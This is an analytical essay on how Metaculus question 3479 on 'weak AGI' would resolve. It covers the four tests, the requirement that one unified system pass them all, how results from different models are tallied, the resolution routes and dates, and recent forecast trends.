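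One could argue for accepting the run because a player who gets through several pyramids has plainly learned the game and may have visited every room along the way, since each new pyramid offers another chance to reach rooms missed before. A lenient judge might count rooms across levels, although later pyramids change what the rooms contain. But "all 24 rooms" is one of the few exact numbers in the criteria, and a viewer could easily verify it from a complete recording by marking each room on a map of the first pyramid as Panama Joe enters it.

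## Judging whether one system did it all, and settling the question

A system that passed all four tests would still have to be "unified". The copy of the criteria under Our World in Data's name gives examples of what such a system should be able to do, such as explain its reasoning on an SAT or Winograd problem, or report its progress and identify objects while it plays the game. A bracketed note adds that this is "not really" meant as a test of introspection, so a model's explanation need not accurately describe how it reached its answer. The purpose is to exclude a system "cobbled together" from parts that each specialise in tasks like the four tests.

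In 2020, being able to talk about a task was a good sign that a system was unified, because the programs that explored Montezuma's Revenge could not hold a conversation and the leading language models could not see a screen. Now a chatbot could start a separate game-playing program, read its log and report that Panama Joe had just picked up a key, all without playing the game, so this ability has become a poor sign. The requirement's stated purpose is therefore a better guide than its examples. A trader on the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* called unification "somewhat subjective", which is fair for some system designs but not all.

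### Four ways to build the system

One model in a general-purpose harness would be the easiest arrangement to accept. The criteria require a "single unified software system", which need not be a single neural network, so the harness can be part of it. Ideally, the tester would use the same harness for all four tests. The harness that raised Astra's score in the ARC Prize tests would count as general, since preserving a model's reasoning and condensing long conversations would help with any long task. A harness with routines written for the rooms of Montezuma's Revenge would be more doubtful, and the criteria do not specify how much tailoring is allowed.

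The creator of another Manifold market, *Will an LLM become a Pokèmon Master by the end of 2025?*, had to make a similar judgment. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten Pokémon Blue, but the creator refused to count the run because of substantial changes during the game, such as the addition of a separate "strategist" model to solve boulder puzzles. The creator later confirmed that an autonomous run with a harness built in advance could count. Timing is not the issue for question 3479, because a model added to solve boulder puzzles is just as specialised whether it is installed before the game or halfway through.

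The unity clause rules out a model that calls a ready-made program to play the game, because that program is a part specialised for one of the four tasks. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* considers the question "resolved in spirit" since 2020, citing the generality of GPT-3 and Agent57. But GPT-3 is a language model and Agent57 is a game player, the kind of pair that someone might have joined to get around the clause. A program that the model writes for itself during the run is harder to classify. The model's general ability produced it, so it is more like a player's notes than an added part, but the criteria do not cover it.

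Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrower task, raises a different problem. After GPT-4 came out, the software designer Andy Matuschak was "pretty confident" that a specially fine-tuned version could pass the first three tests. The unity clause does not rule that out, since one version would pass all three. It does exclude four versions that are each tuned for one test, even if they share an interface, because no single version would meet all the conditions.

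Montezuma's Revenge complicates this, because the system has to be "able to learn" the game, and learning may change the model. Suppose a model passes the other three tests, and a copy of it then trains on the game for 90 hours and explores every room, but gets much worse at mathematics. On a literal reading, the original model probably qualifies, because the copy's training showed that it can learn the game. A judge who wanted one system to have all four abilities at the same time would disagree, and the wording allows either reading.

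The criteria also don't settle most cases in which a product routes requests among several models. The product is arguably a single system if every model is a generalist and the router only sends easy questions to a cheaper one, but it is a bundle if the router sends exam pages to a mathematics model and the Atari screen to a game-playing model. Many products could fall in between. The criteria don't require it, but a useful check is to switch off the router and see whether any one of the models passes all four tests alone.

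### Adding up different models' results

According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor who studies AI, posted a tally of the four tests on X on 14 February 2026. He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game.

Some of these entries are doubtful in themselves, since GPT-3 fell well short of 90% on WinoGrande and GPT-4.5's result came from five-minute chats. But even if all three were beyond dispute, they would show only that three different models had each passed one test, and the criteria require one model to pass every test. GPT-3, for example, could not process images, so it could not have read the exam pages. If a fourth model had explored all 24 rooms, Mollick's list would have been complete, but still no system would have qualified.

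Mollick may well have been right about what the newest of the three could do. GPT-4.5 would probably have passed the Winograd and SAT tests too, and anyone with access to it could have checked. It is less safe to assume that a newer model will pass the Turing test because an older one did, since a model can get better at mathematics without getting better at passing for a person, and even GPT-4.5 did well only with its persona.

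The tally became less accurate as it spread. Mollick repeated it on 10 March, citing a post by Stefan Schubert. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) suggested that the missing game was something like Breakout or Space Invaders, which are much easier for a program to learn. gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI* quoted Mollick's joke that "the labs could do the funniest thing right now", presumably meaning that one of them could finish the list by playing the game. To settle the question, that lab would also have to run the other three tests on the same model.

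The same problem arises in a more careful assessment, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published a week after OpenAI released Astra. The society, which has its own conference and journal, compared Astra's results with a long list of proposed tests of general intelligence. It had no Astra result for Turing's imitation game, so it entered "Prior GPT evidence" instead.

Unlike Mollick, the society made clear which evidence came from other systems. OpenAI had just announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, but a stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only formalised and verified it. The society warned that abilities demonstrated across several systems are "not necessarily capabilities demonstrated by GPT-6 Astra". By that standard, the earlier models' results are good reason to expect Astra to pass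 a Turing test, but they do not count as a pass.

### Demonstrations, statements and votes

The question can resolve if someone directly demonstrates that a system meets the criteria, or if the developers of an existing system make a "confident credible statement" that it is able to meet them. Anyone can provide the demonstration, so a hobbyist's recording of the game could count. The statement is the easier route because the system only has to be "able" to pass, so its developers could in principle vouch for it without having run every test. The statement would still have to be credible, and a trader on the Manifold market compared relying on industry experts to asking a car salesman how good the car is.

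OpenAI's best-known claims about Astra do not qualify. Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" at a briefing before the launch but called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Brockman went further in an interview that the AGI Society quotes: "For me personally, I do think we're there." The society points out that he did not specify a definition, a test or a threshold.

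Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived", but Nvidia did not develop Astra, and The Next Web (2026) noted that Huang had sold OpenAI the chips. A statement that could resolve question 3479 would name Astra and confirm that it can pass a Loebner-type test, score 90% on WinoGrande, and meet the question's other criteria.

If people dispute whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts decide by majority vote. The author chooses the experts "in good faith" and needs only one of them to agree with him, so his view will probably prevail. The criteria do not specify who can raise a dispute, what evidence the three must consider, or who replaces the author if he is unavailable. The lack of a replacement could matter because the question may stay open until 2200.

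Metaculus uses a committee vote only to settle disputes over question 3479, but lists it as a third way to resolve the harder question about "general" AI, whether or not anyone objects. The difference may be small in practice, because any public claim that a system qualifies will probably start a dispute.

### Which date counts

The resolution date is the first day on which a talk, press release, paper or other public report describes the system "and its capabilities". The system can be "subsequently judged to satisfy the criteria", so a slow decision by the committee does not delay the date. The wording is less clear about a system whose abilities become known gradually.

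Astra can serve as an example. OpenAI announced it on 3 September 2026. Suppose that its run at Montezuma's Revenge holds up, that it passes the two written tests, and that researchers publish a successful Turing test with expert judges on 15 March 2027. On 10 May 2027 the author and his two experts vote that Astra qualifies. There are three candidate dates:

- **3 September 2026** is correct if "its capabilities" means a general account of what the system can do.
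- **15 March 2027** is correct if the phrase means the abilities that the four tests measure, because that is the first day on which the public could learn about all of them.
- **10 May 2027** has no support in the wording, since it is only the date of the judgment.

March is the better date. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with results in research mathematics, unfamiliar games and cybersecurity, which are weak evidence of whether Astra can pass for a person. The question's title also refers to when the system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", and in this example nobody finishes testing Astra until March.

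The argument for September is that a forecaster who predicted September 2026 would have been right about the technology, and it would be unfair for them to lose points because the testers took six months. That is a reasonable complaint about the rule, but it does not change the most natural reading of its wording.

The word "first" could also cause trouble if testers later found that an older model could pass everything, since that model would arguably be the first weakly general system. Under the March reading, this usually wouldn't change the date, because the public would learn of the older model's abilities later. Under the September reading, the date would move back to the older model's launch. The criteria contain no procedure for reopening a resolved question.

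### If nobody runs the tests

One trader asked Victor Li, who created the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, what would happen if nobody attempted the Loebner-type test but experts thought a system would pass. Li replied that he would resolve the market to "yes" if he believed the system qualified and a majority of industry experts agreed. The criteria for question 3479 do not explicitly allow this discretion, but the three voters might have something close to it, since they would have to decide whether a system is "able" to pass and could rely on related evidence.

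Time and money are probably not the main obstacles to testing. WinoGrande and old SAT papers are easy to get. A Turing test needs people, but in the 2018 Loebner format, four judges and four confederates could test one model in a single 25-minute session if the model talked to all the judges at once. Ten such sessions, enough for a rough check on reliability, would take a little over four hours. Recruiting experts would take longer, but this is still a small project for an AI company. But the companies have little to gain from it, because passing an old chatbot contest would impress customers less than proving a theorem.

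The question could therefore stay open for years after a qualifying system exists. Forecasters have to predict both when such a system will appear and how soon someone will test it.

### Where the question stands

The question still appears to be open in December 2026. The latest listing on Metaculus, probably from 26 October, shows no resolution and gives a median of 3 September 2027. Neither the author nor the administrators appear to have ruled or commented publicly on whether Astra qualifies.

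Before that, the forecast had been moving later. When Li opened his market, the community prediction was 18 October 2025. The median for Anthony's question was 19 April 2027 in August 2025 and 11 April 2028 in March 2026. By June 2026 it was 23 June 2028 on Metaculus, fourteen months later than it had been the previous August. Mollick remarked in March 2026 that forecasters now expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. He probably meant the last months before the release, since the median in April 2022 was 2032.

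The latest median is almost ten months earlier than June's. The question gained 65 comments between the two listings, while the harder question gained 16. The extra discussion may have been about Astra, but the counts alone do not show that.

The range around the latest median is more informative. Forecasters gave a 25% chance that the resolution date would fall before 23 September 2026 and a 25% chance that it would fall after 1 November 2029. If the listing dates from October, the first of those dates had already passed, so forecasters saw about one chance in four that a system already known to the public would later turn out to qualify. Some of that probability may come from old forecasts that people never updated. The listing could also date from July, before Astra's release, in which case both dates were still in the future and the forecast was not a judgment of Astra.
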